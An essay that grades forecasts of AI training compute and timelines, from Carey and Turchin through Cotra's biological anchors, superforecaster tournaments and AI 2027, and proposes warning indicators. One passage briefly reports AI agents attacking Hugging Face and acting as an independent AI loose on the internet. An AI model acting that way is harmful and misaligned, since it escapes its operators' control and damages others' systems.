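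Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such fast growth would soon become unaffordable. He estimated that the computation for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had cost about $10 million including earlier experiments. Hardware prices were falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so nearly all the growth had to come from higher spending. He assumed a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the US government $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Companies would then reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend to ten years.

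In his footnotes, Carey mistakenly used the time compute takes to grow tenfold as its growth per year. With this corrected, the cost of the largest run would have risen tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, instead of every 1.1 to 1.4. This brings each limit forward by a few months and strengthens his argument.

He also reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee he expected the trend to continue for five years using only proven hardware, but it broke down much sooner. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute would have grown about 460-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, staying on the trend would have required a training run 3,000 times larger than GPT-4's, costing between $170 billion and $1.4 trillion.

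Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it slowed long before anyone reached his spending limits. Epoch AI dates the slowdown in the largest runs to around 2018. Its tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, but runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build.

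Ending the trend at AlphaGo Zero also exaggerated it. Unlike most other large models, AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to generate data by playing games against itself. Epoch AI finds that compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 if it leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a sister program. Including them lowers the figure to 3.3-fold, because they raise the level from which later growth starts.

Training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, close to the fivefold annual trend that Epoch AI finds for leading language models since 2020. A forecaster could have predicted this reasonably well using data from before GPT-3, which showed growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Extending those rates from GPT-3 gives a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, which includes GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵.

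Carey's ceiling was also too low, because he tied it to the research budgets of 2018. Anthropic, which did not exist then, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That rate is about $40 billion a year, twice what Carey thought a company could spend on one experiment, although Anthropic divides the money among many experiments. Forecasters can use a spending ceiling to predict when a trend will end only if they also predict AI revenue.

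His compute milestones were more useful. Using a middle estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second for the brain, he calculated that matching its computation over an 18-year childhood would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the trend would reach that total within 3.5 years, by early 2022. At the slower rate of fivefold growth a year from GPT-4, the largest runs would have reached it in 2025, about three years later.

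### Turchin's projection

Turchin divided the growth of AI hardware into three trends: progress in chip manufacturing, larger research budgets and specialised AI chips. In the accounting identity, better manufacturing and specialised chips raise price-performance, while larger budgets raise spending. He treated OpenAI's figure of tenfold yearly growth as the combined effect of all three. He still cited that figure in his 2021 version, more than a year after GPT-3 had fallen far below the trend.

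The part Carey got right was that budgets had room to grow by two or three orders of magnitude. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final training run probably cost about $3 million. The one for GPT-4.5 cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, so spending on the largest runs has grown 40- to 400-fold.

The forecast for specialised chips was much too optimistic, largely because it was based on manufacturers' promises. Intel, for example, promised a 100-fold improvement between 2017 and 2020, which is 4.6-fold a year. The speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly fourfold in three years.

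Turchin also projected that language models' parameter counts, growing tenfold a year, would reach 100 trillion by 2024, about as many as the human brain has synapses. But GPT-4's training compute would have been enough to train a conventional model of that size on only about 33 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of what GPT-3 was trained on. Developers got better results from smaller models trained on more text, so the parameter count stopped being a good measure of progress.

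Turchin's hardware threshold could not give a date, because the Summit supercomputer had already passed it. He had set the threshold at 10¹⁶ operations per second, a cautious estimate of the brain's speed. He concluded that algorithms had become the main limit. If so, his date before 2030 had to rest on his other evidence, including test scores, expert surveys and curves fitted to the history of technology. One of those curves put the start of upheaval in 2021. That year he acknowledged that some of his earliest dates, for 2021 and 2022, had failed. He moved the earliest plausible arrival to about 2025 and kept "before 2030" as the safer statement.

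The agreement among Turchin's methods, which he treated as support, is weak evidence. Faster hardware raises test scores, and experts answering surveys have seen both, so these methods are not independent. The historical curves don't measure any driver of AI progress, and they depend on which events their makers count as revolutions.

The clearest test in Turchin's definition of dangerous AI is whether the AI speeds up the creation of weapons of mass destruction by several orders of magnitude. No public evidence shows that AI does this for biological weapons. The evidence is much stronger for computer viruses, which he also counts as weapons, because OpenAI's Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face resembled the independent AI loose on the internet that he describes, but they did not outperform people at most tasks.

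On the public evidence, dangerous AI in Turchin's strict sense had not arrived by November 2026. He gave it only about a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, which now looks too low, if anything. In the illustrative baseline, even a 1,000-fold gap closes in autumn 2029. His warning was sensible, but his method was poor because it relied on promises about chips and on parameter counts, both of which would have misled anyone who copied it.

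### Cotra's biological anchors

The foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to forecast when human-level AI would arrive (Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*). Her 2020 model estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly. It works in three steps.

She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. Because the amount was unknown, she combined six estimates, or "anchors". One uses the computation a person's brain performs during childhood, and another uses all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems. A third assumes that the model needs about as many parameters as the human genome contains. The other three start from a neural network that runs at about the speed of the brain, and differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether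 it did well. Each lesson takes far more compute if feedback comes after a month instead of a second. The combined distribution runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

She then forecast hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the three gives the effective compute a developer could afford each year.

Finally, she compared this amount with the distribution. If 30% of the distribution lies below what developers can afford in a given year, there is a 30% chance that they can afford transformative AI by then. Her best guesses gave a chance of about 46% by 2050. In 2022 she moved her overall median from 2050 to 2040.

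Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) uses a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare Cotra's predicted growth rates with later measurements. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. At her predicted rate, the growth that actually happened in five years would have taken more than nine.

Her forecasts for spending and hardware were close, but she expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year, and the measured rate was threefold. On a log scale, this gap accounts for 77% of the total error. Most of the rest came from training runs that kept getting longer, which she had not modelled.

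Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers, equivalent to a 1.7-fold improvement a year, but lowered it because she thought researchers could make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined task than on a general ability. Without that adjustment, her error on algorithms would have been about a third smaller. The rest of the error came from relying on a task that was already easy by then and had less room for improvement than frontier AI.

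Her figure looks more accurate if much of the measured progress depends on scale. Gundlach estimates progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. The larger mistake would then be treating algorithmic progress as independent of compute, because far larger training runs also made new methods more valuable.

### What superforecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on existential risks and 80 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions closely matched the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' answers into that model.

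| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | above both by 2023, on Epoch AI's estimate |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 2.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $40 million in 2023; $130 million to $1.2 billion by early 2025 |
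| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 to 10 months |
| Time for the compute a task needs to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 8 months (4 to 12 is plausible) |

The table compares growth rates that Cotra and the superforecasters gave mostly for the decades after 2025 with measurements mostly from earlier years. Cotra expected spending to grow faster until 2025 than afterwards, so the table makes her forecast look less accurate than it was. The superforecasters' answer on algorithms is also less comparable than the table suggests, because the question covered only image classification.

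The first row depends heavily on definitions. The earlier example of a $30,000 chip gave about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which matches the superforecasters' figure. Assuming better utilisation, a longer service life or the discounts that large companies get would raise that result. The growth rates are a better test because such assumptions mostly cancel out.

The superforecasters almost certainly underestimated spending. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by the central estimate OpenAI had already spent more than that on GPT-4. Hadshar notes that they made this forecast after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date. The superforecasters' reasons seemed sensible. Training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting back, and many forecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Some used outdated hardware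 prices, and so predicted that future computing would cost more than it already did. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose success gave companies a reason to spend far more.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090, four decades later than with her own. Spending growth caused more of the difference than any other input. The experts' answers were closer to Cotra's, often by a factor of ten, but still produced dates similar to the superforecasters'. So both groups underestimated progress because they did not expect investors to pay for it.

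The superforecasters' own forecasts were later still, with a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with 35% from the model using their inputs. They also gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100, but a 3.75% chance that it would do so by 2070. An event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date, so these answers do not reflect a careful calculation.

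### The objection that hardware would slow down

Critics at the time had focused on a different input, hardware prices. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argued that the assumed halving of prices every 2.5 years was too fast. Prices had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and chips were approaching physical limits. Its author thought there was about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

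So far, prices have fallen faster than even Cotra expected. A reader commenting on the post argued that general chip prices were the wrong guide, because AI-specific chips, better networking and shorter number formats could beat the general trend for perhaps ten years. This has largely happened. The reader may also be right that these gains won't last into later decades, since number formats can't keep shrinking. Another reader noted that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows. If that continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's output by about 2080.

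The post's other objection has held up better. Cotra gave her three growth forecasts as single numbers, so the final distribution reflected her uncertainty about the threshold but not about the growth rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* predicted that correcting this would make the dates later as well as less certain. But wider ranges also make early dates more likely. If Cotra had allowed algorithms to improve anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, the fast end would have given total growth of 8.3-fold, fairly close to the real figure. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

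### The part that nobody can grade yet

A forecast depends on how much compute AGI requires as well as on growth rates. An Astral Codex Ten article argues that doubts about the individual anchors matter little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a response to that article, argues that estimating the required compute was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Yet a later version of the model by Tom Davidson gives 2030 instead of 2043 with measured growth rates.

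That date matches what many forecasters now believe, but their agreement doesn't confirm Cotra's threshold. Only the arrival of transformative AI would do that. So far, she appears to have chosen the right drivers but badly misjudged one growth rate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, expected Cotra's calculation to fail because somebody would discover a new method that made it irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones. No new method has made the calculation irrelevant, and training compute remains a good guide to progress, but he was right that AI would probably arrive sooner than Cotra's median.

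### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes AI progress month by month. Kokotajlo had kept the general approach of Cotra's model but replaced her anchors with his own estimates of the compute required. In early 2026, he and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

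The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the milestone would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028, close to the mid-2028 median that Kokotajlo gave in April 2026.

This grade covers less than a year, and the early part of the scenario is the least controversial. The scenario's most important claim is that AI will greatly speed up AI research in 2027. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled since October 2025, the 65% figure is already out of date. The grade also averages many measures, so it can't show which driver fell behind. The authors' separate forecasts for computing and research speed will be more informative.

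### Signs that an estimate is failing

Somebody could have noticed early that each of these forecasts was wrong. By mid-2020, GPT-3's training run was more than 200 times smaller than OpenAI's trend implied. Within months of the forecasting tournament, a single model had cost more to train than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Forecasters can catch such errors sooner if they decide in advance what measurement would make them change their predicted date.

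The table applies this to the baseline forecast of 2.9 years for a 1,000-fold gap. Each row changes only one thing.

| Driver | What to watch | Baseline | Warning sign | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | computing performance per dollar of new chips, with number formats held constant | 1.5-fold a year | below 1.2-fold across a whole chip generation | 3 to 4 months later |
| Spending | laboratories' revenue, loans without a guarantor, orders for 2028 | 2.5-fold a year | growth of 1.2-fold | at least 15 months later |
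| Algorithms | compute needed to match a year-old model without copying its outputs | a third as much each year | half as much | 7 months later |
| AI's help with research | pace of capability gains at several laboratories | steady | twice the old pace | 17 months earlier |
| Government | an enforceable limit on research computing | none | a sixfold cut comes into force | 9 months later for each year it lasts |
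| Threshold | dangerous abilities in smaller models | 1,000 times today's effective compute | 100 times proves to be enough | 11 months earlier |

The spending indicator deserves the most attention because it delays the date the most and gives the longest notice. The delay would exceed 15 months if algorithmic progress slowed along with computing. Data centres take about two years to build, so a shortage of finance shows up in loans and orders long before laboratories run short of chips.

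Hardware trends have to be observed for longer before they justify changing a forecast. A forecaster who reacted to the flat period before buyers moved to Blackwell would have changed the date for no good reason, so the table sets the minimum observation period at a whole generation of chips.

Progress in algorithms is hard to check, mainly because data is missing. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and a developer that is behind the leaders can appear efficient because it trained its model on a stronger model's outputs. Outside researchers can avoid both problems by retraining an older model, as Karpathy did with GPT-2, but only if the model is small enough for them to afford.

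A doubling of the pace at one laboratory is weaker evidence than the same change at several. METR's finding about Anthropic would be much more convincing if Google DeepMind and OpenAI showed a similar acceleration on tests that the companies did not design. If only Anthropic sped up, it may have been catching up in areas where its rivals were ahead.

The threshold indicator usually comes last, since nobody can observe a dangerous ability until a model has it. Partial results can give some warning, because the number of steps a model completes in a long network attack, or the improvement novices show in a randomised laboratory trial, can rise well before a model finishes the whole task. Testing smaller and older models in the same way would show how much compute the ability needs. If a model with a tenth of the expected effective compute passes, the forecaster should make the predicted date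 almost a year earlier, even if every growth rate is on trend.
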